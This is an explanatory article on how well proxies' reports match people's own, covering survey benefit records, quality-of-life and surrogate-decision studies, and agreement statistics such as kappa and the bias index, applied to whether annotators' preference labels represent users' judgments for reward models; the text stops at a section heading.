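Whether a cause of error appears to matter can depend on the measure used. Proxies underrated emotional functioning by 7.00 points when patients had some cognitive impairment and by 2.63 points when they had none. The share of pairs more than 20 points apart was also higher with impairment, at 33.7% compared with 18.0%. But concordance was nearly the same, at 0.60 and 0.59, so a study that reported only concordance would have missed the difference.

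### From scores to choices

Annotators often choose between two replies instead of scoring one. The simplest measure is then the percentage of pairs on which user and annotator make the same choice. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa as well:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a thousand users each see a long and a short answer to their own question and choose one, and an annotator also chooses one from each pair. The middle column of the table shows one possible result, and the right-hand column shows another, with different annotators and users.

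| | Annotators favour length | Annotators do not favour length |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose long | 400 | 325 |
| Both choose short | 250 | 325 |
| Only the annotator chooses long | 250 | 175 |
| Only the user chooses long | 100 | 175 |
| Agreement | 65% | 65% |
| Kappa | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Annotators' bias towards length | 15 points | 0 points |

In the middle column, annotators choose the long answer 65% of the time and users 50%. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose long in 0.65 × 0.50 = 32.5% of pairs and both short in 0.35 × 0.50 = 17.5%, so chance agreement is 50%. Observed agreement is 65%, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.30. In the right-hand column, annotators and users each choose long half the time, so chance agreement is also 50%, and kappa is again 0.30.

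The two sets of annotators would nonetheless affect a reward model differently. Those in the middle column pick the long answer against the user's wishes 250 times and the short one 100 times. A reward model trained on their choices would learn to overrate length, and more labels from similar annotators would not correct this. The disagreements in the right-hand column may be mostly noise, in which case more labels would help average them out.

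The 15-point bias is the annotators' share of long choices minus the users' share. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, call this the bias index and suggest reporting it beside kappa. They also describe McNemar's test, which checks whether chance alone could easily produce a split as uneven as 250 to 100. It could not, and a 95% confidence interval for the bias runs from about 11 to 19 points.

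A zero in the bottom row doesn't prove that annotators are unbiased, though. Suppose half the pairs in the right-hand column are about programming and half about health. On programming, only the annotator chooses long in 150 pairs and only the user does in 25. On health, the figures are reversed. Annotators then favour length by 25 points on programming and brevity by 25 points on health, and these preferences cancel out in the total. A table about length also wouldn't reveal annotators' shared liking for, say, formal language. Researchers have to decide which features and topics to check.

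Kappa also falls when one answer is much more common than the other, even if the observers agree just as often. In the data that Kowalska and colleagues use, two veterinary eye specialists judged whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 of the 60 left eyes, or 88%, but because almost every eye passed, chance agreement was 86% and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the figures to make passes and fails about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

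That doesn't make the 0.18 wrong, because the specialists agreed on a fail for only one dog and disagreed about seven others. If the purpose is to catch the few unfit dogs, 88% is the misleading number. The same would hold for annotators looking for rare harmful replies, so it is best to report agreement on "yes" and "no" separately. If a and d are the numbers of joint "yes" and joint "no" answers, and b and c are the numbers of each kind of disagreement, agreement on "yes" is 2a ÷ (2a + b + c) and agreement on "no" is 2d ÷ (2d + b + c). For the dogs, agreement was 94% on passes and 22% on fails.

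### Why both people must judge the same thing

All of these calculations need a paired design, in which the person concerned and the proxy judge the same case. Many surveys instead have self-reports from some people and proxy reports about others. The difference between the two averages may not come from disagreement alone, because the reason someone needed a proxy may also affect the answer. Roydhouse, Gutman and colleagues (2018) analysed a national cancer survey in *Proxy and patient reports of health-related quality of life*. Proxies in that survey answered for patients who were older and more often incurable, so lower scores from proxies could partly reflect worse health.

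Schwarz and Wellens (1994), in *Cognitive Dynamics of Proxy Responding*, judged most of the then available comparisons of self-reports with proxy reports "seriously flawed" because interviewers had typically turned to a proxy when the person they wanted was unavailable. People who are seldom at home probably differ from those who are often there, so comparing the two groups mixes that difference with the proxies' errors.

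Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences the survey recorded. *Assessing the proxy response bias of EQ–5D-3 L in general population*, a Chinese household study, matched people who had proxies with similar people who answered for themselves, but it still concludes that finding the "real" bias would take a paired design. *Does who responds matter?* examines a US survey that uses proxies when a physical or mental condition prevents someone from answering. It found differences in disability rates but does not conclude that proxy reporting caused them.

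A developer can make the same mistake. Suppose users approve of 80% of the replies they rate and annotators approve of 70% of a different batch. The annotators may be harsher, their batch may contain harder questions, or satisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating. If annotators judge the same replies that users rated, the last two explanations are ruled out.

In paired studies, the two people must answer separately, or they will influence each other. Van der Linden and colleagues put couples in separate rooms at the start of their study, but there is no record of how hospitals in the glioma trials kept the answers independent. Likewise, annotators should not see the user's rating or any later message that reveals it, such as "thanks, perfect".

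The people who agree to take part may also be unusual. When Schwarz and Wellens tried to recruit couples from an existing survey, very few volunteered once they learned that the study would measure agreement within the couple. The 271 couples who completed it agreed more than couples in other samples. A paired study can also include only people who can answer, which leaves out many of those who most need proxies. Caramanna and colleagues found that patients they had excluded for missing cognitive tests did worse on some of the remaining tests. Users who agree to rate replies and share their conversations are a selected group too, so a good result with them may not extend to users with private or distressing questions.

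### How often users agree with themselves

A user's choice is partly noise, which no annotator can be expected to predict. Bland and Altman point out that when an established method gives varying results for the same person, even a perfect new method will fail to match it.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a rough idea of how consistently users judge chatbot replies. The researchers asked 87 people to compare pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one reply in each pair drew on stored information about the person. Three days later, ten of the participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had first rated a reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better".

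This inconsistency limits how often an annotator could match users' choices. Suppose each user has a stable preference for every pair but randomly picks the other reply 20% of the time. A user's two choices on the same pair will then match if both follow the preference (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both go against it (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), for the observed total of 68%. An annotator who knew every stable preference would match a single recorded choice 80% of the time.

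That is the most favourable case. At the other extreme, users might be certain about 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. They would again repeat 68% of their choices, but the best possible annotator would match only 68%. The highest agreement an annotator could reach is therefore between 68% and 80%, provided that the two sessions were independent and users' underlying preferences had not changed. An annotator who agrees with users 65% of the time is much closer to that limit than to 100%.

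The 68% is itself rough. Seventy-five comparisons from 75 different people would give a confidence interval of about 57% to 79%, and these came from only ten people, so the interval is probably wider. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of those who didn't repeat a choice may have switched to a tie rather than to the other option. And the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially, which may have made people more consistent than they would be on ordinary pairs.

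Because users were inconsistent, the researchers tested their models only on clear preferences. Their reward model, trained on users' judgments, predicted 72.8% of these preferences, close to the 73.9% that users repeated when asked again. An AI judge without that training predicted 59.6%, so users' inconsistency explains only part of its errors.

The correlation between two sets of scores has a similar ceiling. In classical test theory, it cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is how well a measure agrees with itself when repeated. For physical impact, the multiple sclerosis questionnaire had reliabilities of 0.94 for patients and 0.87 for proxies, which gives a ceiling of about 0.90. The correlation between patients' and partners' scores at the follow-up visit was 0.86. For psychological impact, the ceiling was about 0.85 and the correlation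 was only 0.65. The ceilings are approximate because the reliabilities come from other samples, but the results suggest that partners had a good idea of the patient's physical state and were missing something about the psychological one.

User inconsistency doesn't explain every error. In the invented example, users chose long and short answers equally often, so random changes of mind would cancel out and could not produce a 15-point bias towards length.

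### What a report on annotators should contain

A reader can judge whether annotators' labels are a fair substitute for users' judgments only if the report gives, at a minimum:

- the exact question that users and annotators answered, and how the researchers kept their answers independent;
- the numbers of users, annotators and items, how the researchers chose them, and which users are missing;
- for choices, all four cells of the table, from which anyone can calculate agreement, kappa and bias;
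- for scores, the mean difference and the limits of agreement, beside a tolerance set in advance;
- the direction of disagreement on features that are likely to matter, such as length or tone, with separate figures for different kinds of request;
- how often users repeat their own judgments;
- confidence intervals that allow for several judgments coming from the same person.

Developers more often report how well annotators agree with one another, which is cheaper to measure because it requires no users. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* notes that researchers often call agreement between raters "reliability" and agreement with a reference standard "validity". High reliability is no evidence of validity. For example, three annotators who always choose the longer answer agree with one another 100% of the time, but they match users only in the cases where users want the longer answer,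 which could be all of them or none.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way of seeing where such shared errors come from. They treat a label as the true value plus three kinds of error:

label = true value + item error + annotator error + situational error

Situational error comes from things like tiredness, while annotator error comes from a person's lasting habits or lack of expertise. Adding annotators averages out situational error, as well as errors from habits that differ from person to person. Item error comes from the item itself, such as an ambiguous sentence that leads everyone to the same mistake, so it remains however many people label the item. When the true value is what a particular user wanted, a request that omits something important about the user's situation has the same effect. Annotators may all fill the gap with the same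 wrong guess, much as Republicans and Independents shared a mistaken picture of what offends Democrats.

Low agreement among annotators is more informative, because it limits how often they can match users. When two annotators choose different replies from a pair, only one can have chosen the reply the user preferred. If they disagree on 40% of pairs, they can match users on at most 80% of pairs on average, even if both match the user on every pair where they agree.

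## How large proxy errors are in surveys and health research

In 1988 Jeffrey Moore reviewed the survey research and found little convincing evidence that people's own answers are more accurate than answers somebody else gives for them, although most people would expect them to be. Much of that research compared self-reports about some people with proxy reports about others, which mixed proxies' errors with real differences between the two groups.

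A paired design avoids this problem. But as Biggs (1992) points out in *Self/Proxy Respondent Rules and Data Quality*, it shows only that the two answers differ, and researchers need an outside record to tell which is right. Few studies have both paired answers and records. The best evidence on government benefits comes from records without paired answers, while the best evidence on jobs and income has only the pairs.

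### Benefits, jobs and income

*Proxy Reports* (Moore, 2010), a 1990 paper that the US Census Bureau later put online, compares survey answers about eight benefit programmes with the agencies' own records. The answers came from two rounds of interviews in 1983 and 1984 for the Survey of Income and Program Participation. About a third of that survey's interviews were with a proxy, another member of the household. After exclusions, the comparison covered about 7,550 people for the federal programmes and 5,200 for the state ones.

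The table shows how often survey answers left out a benefit the person was receiving, averaged over the four months each interview covered.

| Programme | Self, round 1 | Proxy, round 1 | Self, round 2 | Proxy, round 2 | Recipients with a proxy (rounds 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to Families with Dependent Children | 46.8% | 77.3% | 48.2% | 75.4% | 22 and 19 |
| Food stamps | 25.3% | 36.1% | 24.1% | 48.3% | 36 and 35 |
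| Unemployment insurance | 41.3% | 54.5% | 43.4% | 51.5% | 68 and 74 |
| Workers' compensation | 44.5% | 73.3% | 57.1% | 75.0% | 15 and 12 |
| Federal civil service pension | 15.9% | 16.7% | 11.7% | 28.6% | 6 and 7 |
| Social security | 5.6% | 9.9% | 5.6% | 8.4% | 238 and 313 |
| Supplemental Security Income | 26.1% | 24.1% | 26.9% | 20.0% | 29 and 30 |
| Veterans' benefits | 17.8% | 17.3% | 16.2% | 17.8% | 42 and 45 |

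Proxies missed more benefits than self-respondents in both rounds for six of the eight programmes. The difference was statistically significant in both rounds only for Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a cash benefit for poor families. Moore concludes that the results give "only very weak support" to the belief that self-reports are better. That is fair for the eight programmes together but understates the gap of 27 to 31 points for the family benefit. Most of the figures are also based on so few recipients that the tests could easily have missed real differences in the other programmes.

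Self-respondents more often made the opposite mistake of reporting a benefit they didn't receive. In the first round, 1.8% of self-respondents who were not on social security said they were, compared with 0.9% of proxies. This pattern appeared in five programmes, though again only one, social security, showed a significant difference in both rounds.

Combining the two kinds of error makes proxies look more accurate than they were. In the second round, answers about the family benefit were wrong for 1.26% of self-respondents and 0.69% of people with a proxy, even though proxies missed a far larger share of the benefits. The combined error rate was lower for people with a proxy because fewer of them received the benefit (1.0%, compared with 2.7% of self-respondents), and most errors were about recipients.

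Self-respondents also had very high error rates. They failed to report nearly half of the family benefits, so a rule against proxies would have left most of the error in place. Moore also looked for conditions that might make proxies in particular less accurate, but neither a longer gap between the event and the interview nor a larger household consistently did. Moore tentatively suggests that neither group searched their memories very hard. If both were making rough estimates, self-respondents would have made little use of their better knowledge.

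Studies that questioned both the proxy and the person described show that the size of the error depends on the detail required. Biggs describes a British study from 1982 with 1,324 pairs of answers, most of them from husbands and wives. Spouses disagreed less than 10% of the time about facts such as occupation, and 16% of the time about how many days the person had worked in the previous week. On income, they disagreed more than 65% of the time when answers had to match to within £1 a week, but only 20% when they had to fall in the same £50 band. A fifth of spouses said they didn't know the other's income.

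A small American study, with 167 matched records, interviewed students living away from home and a member of their parents' household. In a quarter of cases the relative left out earnings the student had reported, while fewer than 3% of relatives may have reported a job the student did not have. Relatives were more likely to know about jobs with higher pay and longer hours. Students gave their hours and hourly wage 99% of the time, and relatives gave the student's 75% of the time.

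### Quality of life

Quality of life can't be checked against records, so researchers compare proxies' ratings with the person's own. *Family and professionals underestimate quality of life across diverse cultures* (Crocker, Smith and Skevington, 2015) pooled nine studies that used the WHOQOL-BREF, a World Health Organization questionnaire. The studies covered 1,980 pairs in ten countries. Each pair consisted of a person with a physical illness, a mental illness or an intellectual disability, and a family member or professional who acted as their proxy.

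On average, proxies rated social life 4.7 points too low (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 7.6), psychological wellbeing 3.7 points too low (0.6 to 6.8) and physical health 3.1 points too low (0.6 to 5.6). The gap varied with the health condition. Family members did better than professionals on psychological wellbeing and on the quality of the person's surroundings.

Those are modest biases, but the proxies predicted individuals' own ratings poorly. The average correlation between the proxies' ratings and the person's own ranged from 0.28 for social life to 0.44 for physical health. Squaring these correlations shows that the proxies' ratings accounted for about 8% of the variation in people's own social scores and 19% in their physical scores. The glioma patients' proxies also made small errors on average but disagreed widely with particular patients.

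### When only some patients have proxies

Earlier paired studies of cancer patients had mostly found small average gaps. Roydhouse and colleagues found much larger ones in the national cancer survey, which used proxies only when patients did not answer for themselves. The survey included 6,471 living patients with lung or colorectal cancer, of whom 1,011 had a proxy, usually a spouse or child. It scored physical and mental health on scales where the average American scores 50 and the standard deviation is 10. Proxies' scores were 6.7 points lower than patients' for physical health and 6.0 points lower for mental health. Researchers often treat 5 points as a clinically important difference.

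In a survey like this, the gap has two parts:

observed gap = proxy error + difference between the two groups of patients

The gap between proxies' scores and the scores of patients who answered for themselves has two parts. One is proxy error, the difference between the proxies' scores and the scores the same patients would have given. The other is the difference between the scores those patients would have given and the scores of the patients who answered.

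For physical health, patients who answered for themselves gave an average rating of 40.2, and proxies gave an average of 33.6. If the patients with proxies would have rated themselves at 34.6 on average, the proxies were only one point too low, and the rest of the gap arose because sicker patients were more likely to have a proxy. If they would have averaged 40.2, the whole gap was proxy error. We can't tell from the survey which is closer to the truth, because these patients didn't rate themselves.

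Roydhouse and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups that the survey had recorded, including age, education, type and stage of cancer, other illnesses and recent hospital stays. In effect, this compares patients who are similar in these respects. It reduced the gap only slightly, to 5.8 points on both scales.

Adjustment cannot remove the effect of differences that were not recorded. Two patients of the same age with the same stage of cancer may differ greatly in how exhausted they are, and the more exhausted one is more likely to hand a long telephone interview to a spouse. The recorded facts, together with whether a proxy answered, explained only 17% of the variation in physical scores and 16% in mental scores, so unrecorded differences could account for much of the rest. Adjustment can also remove some real proxy error. In this survey, proxies reported the patient's other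 illnesses, so if a pessimistic proxy exaggerated these too, the adjustment would wrongly attribute part of the low score to illness.

The remaining 5.8 points could therefore come mostly from selection, mostly from proxy error or from a mixture of the two. Paired studies can't show which either, because they leave out patients who are too ill to answer. *Response Errors in Labor Surveys* (1987) tried to separate the two causes with a statistical model of men's monthly earnings and found that both were substantial.

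The same problem affects a much larger comparison by Li, Harris and Lu (2015), *Differences in proxy-reported and patient-reported outcomes*. They used six years of a national survey of people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people. They matched 7,780 proxy reports with 7,780 self-reports from different people who were similar in characteristics such as age, income, other illnesses and dementia. They say these details came from Medicare's enrolment and claims data, which a proxy's opinions could not affect.

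The table shows the share of people in each matched group with a reported difficulty. The relative risk is the proxies' share divided by the self-respondents' share.

| Difficulty | Self-reports | Proxy reports | Relative risk before matching | Relative risk after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing money | 14.1% | 54.1% | 8.24 | 3.83 |
| Using the telephone | 8.7% | 32.0% | 6.08 | 3.70 |
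| Making decisions | 13.8% | 39.3% | 5.72 | 2.85 |
| Bathing | 13.6% | 31.6% | 3.38 | 2.32 |
| Walking | 33.6% | 38.9% | 1.49 | 1.16 |
| Depression | 65.8% | 67.9% | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| Seeing | 34.4% | 34.9% | 1.13 | 1.01 |

Li and colleagues call the differences that remain after matching "proxy response bias", and argue that proxies report badly on private or complex matters and well on things they can see. That fits the results for money and eyesight, but not for depression, which is hard for others to see and yet showed almost no gap.

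Selection explains that result better. People who can no longer manage money, use a telephone or make decisions are likely to need someone else to answer a survey for them, whereas many people with depression can answer for themselves. Matching more than halved the relative risk for managing money, and better information about the people might have reduced it further. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some differences between people who had proxies and people who answered for themselves.

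An experiment supports this reading. Lee, Mathiowetz and Tourangeau (2004), in *Perceptions of Disability*, randomly assigned people either to report on their own disabilities or to have someone else in the household do so. They held two interviews, about two weeks apart, with households that had at least two members aged 40 or over. Proxies did not report more disability than people reported about themselves. There was no clear difference in the first interview, and proxies reported less in the second. The study may have missed people with severe disabilities, because it made no special arrangements for those who couldn't use a telephone.

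Lee and colleagues also found that proxies were more consistent than self-respondents from one interview to the next, but that doesn't make them more accurate. A husband who thinks of his wife as healthy may say so both times, while her own answer changes because she had a bad week before one of the interviews.

### Predicting another person's choice

Annotators who compare replies choose on someone else's behalf, as relatives sometimes do for a patient who is unconscious or confused. Most American states direct doctors to turn to such a relative, called a surrogate, who is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made.

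To test how well surrogates predict patients' wishes, researchers describe an imaginary situation, such as a coma after a stroke, to a patient who can still answer. The patient says whether they would want a particular treatment, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report the results of their 2006 review of 16 such studies. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers, surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

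Some of the other 32% may be noise in the patients' own answers. The tests may also be easier than real life, where a surrogate has to absorb complicated medical facts while grieving.

A percentage like this can also make surrogates look more accurate than they are if most patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013) asked 200 patients and their surrogates about treatments for stroke. Overall, surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but kappa was between −0.02 and 0.18 across the four scenarios. The table covers three of the scenarios and also shows how often a surrogate would have been right by always giving the answer most patients gave, calculated from the published counts.

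| Choice offered | Surrogates | Always giving the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot-removal procedure or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

So the surrogates would have done better by ignoring what they knew about the patient and choosing what most patients wanted. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had told them what most patients wanted.

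Shalowitz and colleagues ran a fairer test, with a rule based on earlier surveys of Americans that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the researchers could apply it, the rule was right 78.5% of the time, about as often as surrogates close to the patient (78.4%). These scenarios were easier than average, and some gave no exact odds, so the researchers had to treat optimistic wording as a "yes" and pessimistic wording as a "no".

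Neither discussing the patient's wishes beforehand nor letting patients choose their own surrogate made surrogates more accurate in the 2006 review. In several studies, physicians were less accurate than surrogates. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) reports similar findings from later work. Couples who have discussed the end of life are less likely to say they don't know what their partner wants, but they are not clearly more likely to be right.

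Some individual studies are more encouraging. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) found accuracies from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one study it covers, of 50 pairs, earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. In another, of 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a member of the research team. The second result is more useful for designing a procedure because the researchers arranged the conversation instead of relying on what the family had discussed at home. But both studies are small, and the larger body of evidence goes against them.

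*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) describes a study of African-American dialysis patients in which only 35% of surrogates shared the patient's goals for end-of-life care. Surrogates' confidence in making decisions had little to do with whether they shared those goals. The paper also cites a review in which surrogates predicted patients' wishes better when the scenarios were extreme, when they had to choose one option, and when researchers asked them to decide as the patient would.

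We can't infer from these figures how often an annotator will pick the reply a user would want. Annotators know far less about a user than a relative knows about a patient, but many choices between replies are easier than deciding whether to stay on a ventilator.

### The direction of the error

Relatives of sick adults tend to rate the patients' quality of life lower than the patients do. Clinicians recording the side effects of treatment tend to err in the other direction, missing symptoms that patients report. *Leveraging Patient-Reported Outcome Measures for Optimal Dose Selection* (2025) describes this underreporting by clinicians as a consistent finding across many cancer studies and warns that it can lead drug developers to choose doses that are too high.

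Proxy reports can differ greatly from people's own reports. *Disagreement between patient- and physician-reported outcomes on symptomatic adverse events* (2020) compared symptom reports from about 127 patients with advanced cancer and from their physicians, four weeks into treatment with chemotherapy and the drug cetuximab. Fatigue appeared in 90.6% of patients' reports and 37.1% of physicians'. The figures were 49.6% and 4.0% for pain, 52.4% and 1.6% for insomnia, and 42.5% and 0.8% for breathlessness.

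In two studies from 2026, clinicians sometimes left out symptoms that patients reported or graded them as milder, and how often this happened varied widely by symptom. *Symptom Monitoring in Ovarian Cancer Patients Treated with PARP Inhibitors* found that patients reported joint pain that the physician had not recorded in 70.2% of cases, and unrecorded vomiting in 13.0%. Kappa was no higher than 0.15 for any of the 12 symptoms. *Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity in early-stage breast cancer* found that clinicians gave a lower grade than the patient in 4.6% of cases for vomiting and in up to 70.8% for mucositis, a painful inflammation that often affects the mouth. Clinicians and patients in the breast cancer study used different scales, which may account for some of the difference. A physician may also have known about a symptom and considered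 it too mild to write down.

Studies of children show that relatives can err in either direction. *A comparison of self-reported and proxy-reported health utilities in children* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) combined 30 studies with 15,294 children and 16,103 proxies, most of them parents. A health utility is a score on which 0 stands for death and 1 for perfect health. Proxies' scores were higher than the children's own by 0.034 in the general population and by 0.059 for overweight children. They were lower by 0.034 for asthma, 0.059 for impaired mobility and 0.117 for meningitis.

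The evidence is thin for Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that proxies rate children with mild conditions too high and those with severe conditions too low. Proxies also rated patients with pelvic inflammatory disease 0.123 higher than the patients rated themselves, and for most cancers there was no clear difference. When the researchers analysed the health condition, questionnaire and type of proxy together, only ear disease differed reliably from the general population, and the choice of questionnaire also mattered.

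The largest gap in the review, −0.265 for children with prolonged seizures, may not be proxy error. It comes from comparing 54 children's ratings with 556 proxy ratings, so most of the proxies must have rated children who gave no rating of their own. As in the cancer survey, those children may have been more seriously ill.

Smaller studies also disagree about whether parents rate their children's quality of life higher or lower than the children do. In *Factors influencing agreement between child self-report and parent proxy-reports*, parents of 103 children aged five to eight gave higher ratings than the children did. The intraclass correlation was only 0.09, so the parents' scores were almost no help in predicting their own child's answers. *Elementary School-Aged Children's and Parents' Report of Health-Related Quality of Life* (2023) also found higher ratings from parents of younger children,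 but similar average ratings from parents and older children. By contrast, *Health-Related Quality of Life in Children with Acute Leukaemia* (2026), a review that also covers brain tumours, reports that parents consistently see more impairment than their children do.

Clinicians can also be too pessimistic. The professionals in the WHOQOL-BREF studies, like family members, tended to rate people's quality of life too low. A physician can overlook a patient's fatigue and still rate the patient's quality of life lower than the patient would.

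## Predicting when a proxy will be far off

Proxies who know a person's occupation may still misjudge that person's moods, so an average error is little help in deciding whether to trust proxies on a new subject. Knowing how proxies arrive at their answers is more useful, because each method fails under different conditions.

### How a proxy forms an answer

Suppose a survey asks a woman how often her husband ate out last month. In *Predicting Others’ Behavioral Frequencies*, Bickart, Phillips and colleagues describe three ways she might answer. She can recall the occasions she shared or heard about. She can infer a number from what she knows about him, for instance that he hates cooking. Or she can start from how often she ate out herself and adjust that number. Her husband, if asked about himself, may also rely on a general impression, but he has far more occasions to recall.

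Proxies rely heavily on inference. In one experiment that Schwarz and Wellens describe, people thought aloud while reporting their own or someone else's attitude to political groups such as labour unions. When they answered for themselves, 42.1% of answers drew on features of the group and 14% on their own traits. When they answered for someone else, 11.1% drew on features of the group and 37.5% on that person's traits.

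Proxy reports make other people seem more consistent than they are. Schwarz and Wellens report a survey of 132 people in a German shopping district, who said how much either they or their spouse liked the main political parties. People's own liking for the conservative party was almost unrelated to their liking for the Social Democrats (a correlation of −0.07). When they answered for a spouse, the correlation was −0.57, meaning that the more they thought their spouse liked one party, the less they tended to think the spouse liked the other. Most respondents were women, so this partly compares women's own views with their impressions of their husbands' views. But a survey of 20 couples found a similar pattern for television. Reports of how much a person watched yesterday and on a typical day correlated at 0.52 when people answered for themselves and at 0.83 when they answered for their partner.

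A proxy's answers can be consistent but wrong. An annotator who decides from one clumsy sentence that a user is a beginner may prefer the simpler reply every time. Those choices would look reliable even if the user were an expert writing in a second language.

The form of a question can affect proxies' answers more when they know little about the person. Schwarz and Bienias asked students about weekly television viewing, giving some a range of high answers to choose from and others a range of low ones. The table shows the share who reported more than ten hours a week. Each figure is based on about 25 students.

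| Whom the student described | High range | Low range | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 44% | 12% | 32 points |
| A close friend | 51% | 14% | 37 points |
| A typical undergraduate | 71% | 13% | 58 points |

In a later survey of couples, changing the range of answer options shifted reports about a partner by 26 points and reports about oneself by 24, so people who knew each other well were hardly more suggestible when answering for their partner than for themselves. Annotators usually picture a user more as they would "a typical undergraduate" than as they would a partner. The design of a rating form may therefore influence annotators more than it would users.

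Estimating can be more accurate than recalling particular occasions. Bickart and colleagues had 102 couples plan a holiday they could win. Each partner first spent 20 minutes looking through hotels, restaurants and activities on a computer, which recorded the options they opened. The couple then discussed the holiday, and each partner reported how many options the other had examined. People tended to report too few, especially after a short discussion. They were also less accurate when told to count than when allowed to estimate. A proxy who counts leaves out whatever they never saw or heard about, whereas an estimate can allow for it.

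### What partners know about each other

Sudman, Schwarz and Blair planned a study of 200 pairs of partners living together in Champaign County, Illinois. Both partners took part, so nobody had a proxy just because they were ill or out when the interviewer called. Sudman and three colleagues reported the results in a chapter of *Autobiographical Memory and the Validity of Retrospective Reports* (Schwarz and Sudman, 1994). The table gives the average correlations between people's own answers and their partners' answers about them.

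| Subject of the question | Telephone: more | Telephone: less | Face to face: more | Face to face: less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, by how much the couple discussed it | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Attitudes, by how much the couple discussed them | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Behaviour, by how much they did it together | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

Proxy reports and self-reports agreed slightly better when couples talked about the subject. The improvement was larger when they did the activity together, particularly in the face-to-face interviews. For the number of lunches out in a month, the correlation was 0.87 for couples who often went out to lunch together and 0.03 for those who did not.

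Correlations for individual items were erratic, though. In the face-to-face interviews, the correlation for days missed from work or school was −0.05 with more discussion and 0.82 with less, so the averages are more reliable than any single figure. Proxy reports about shared activities may also be more accurate because both people's answers are the same, rather than because they remember each other's behavior better. If a couple always eats out together, either partner can report how often they eat out themselves and be right about the other.

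*How Well Do You Know Your Partner?* (Menon, Bickart and colleagues, 1995) also found closer agreement between partners who discussed a subject more or took part in it together. According to Bickart and colleagues' summary, knowledge helped partners recall more particular events and make better inferences when they could not recall them. It also made their methods more like those people use to answer for themselves. This suggests that no method is best in all cases, and that even inference can work well if the proxy knows enough.

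Evidence is mixed on whether proxies can reliably report what someone usually does, even when they are wrong about a particular occasion. In the survey of couples, partners' reports of books read for pleasure correlated at 0.84 for the past year but only 0.14 for the past month. For days missed from work, the figures were 0.95 and 0.17. Schwarz and Wellens suggest that both partners rely on a general impression when reporting on a long period. If so, the high correlations may reflect a shared guess. When the question asked directly about a typical month, the correlations were only 0.40 for reading and −0.05 for missed days, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

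### How visible the subject is

The best-supported predictor of how far off a proxy will be is whether they can observe what they are judging. A daughter can watch her father climb the stairs, but she has to infer how frightened he is of falling, or imagine how she would feel in his place.

Higashi, Hays and colleagues (2005), in *Do proxies reflect patients' health concerns about urinary incontinence and gait problems?*, interviewed 43 patients aged 75 or over and the person each considered most knowledgeable about their health. The intraclass correlation between their answers was 0.63 for physical health, 0.52 for concerns about incontinence and 0.29 for fear of falling. Part of this contrast comes from the wording. On fear and incontinence, proxies were asked how concerned they themselves were about the patient, not how concerned they thought the patient was, which adds an intra-proxy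 gap. One proxy, a fiancé, also disagreed so strongly with the patient about falling that excluding the pair raised the correlation for fear to 0.40.

*Agreement between older adult patient and caregiver proxy symptom reports* (Kroenke, Stump and Monahan, 2022) provides a fairer comparison, because caregivers answered all the questions in the same form. Among 188 patient-caregiver pairs, the intraclass correlation was 0.58 for pain, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.25 for depression. Inconsistent answers cannot explain all of the disagreement. When some participants answered again a day later, the results implied that the correlation between patients' and caregivers' depression scores could be at most about 0.76, but it was 0.34.

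Agreement on individual symptoms shows that physical problems are not always visible to a proxy. Kappa was 0.56 for trouble hearing and 0.49 for trouble walking, compared with 0.18 for irritability and 0.16 for trouble concentrating. But it was only 0.07 for trouble with urination, a physical problem that people tend to keep private.

*Using Proxies to assess Quality of Life* (Rand and Caiels, 2015) reviewed 79 articles and found the same pattern in studies of dementia, stroke, brain injury, Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis and cancer. In one exception, a study of people with Parkinson's disease, carers agreed with patients about both pain and mobility. In another, proxies for people with intellectual disabilities did poorly even on physical health.

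Visibility matters outside health research too. *Lessons Learned from Conducting Paired Cognitive Interview Studies* (Katz, Luck and Fulton, 2022) describes a US Census Bureau test of survey questions on pairs of people who shared a home. Questions about using email and text messages had some of the highest match rates. A question about looking at health records online had a match rate below 50%, although it was also a yes-or-no question. The test had only 14 pairs, but the contrast makes sense because people who live together often message each other and seldom read each other's medical records.

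### How much the proxy has seen of the person

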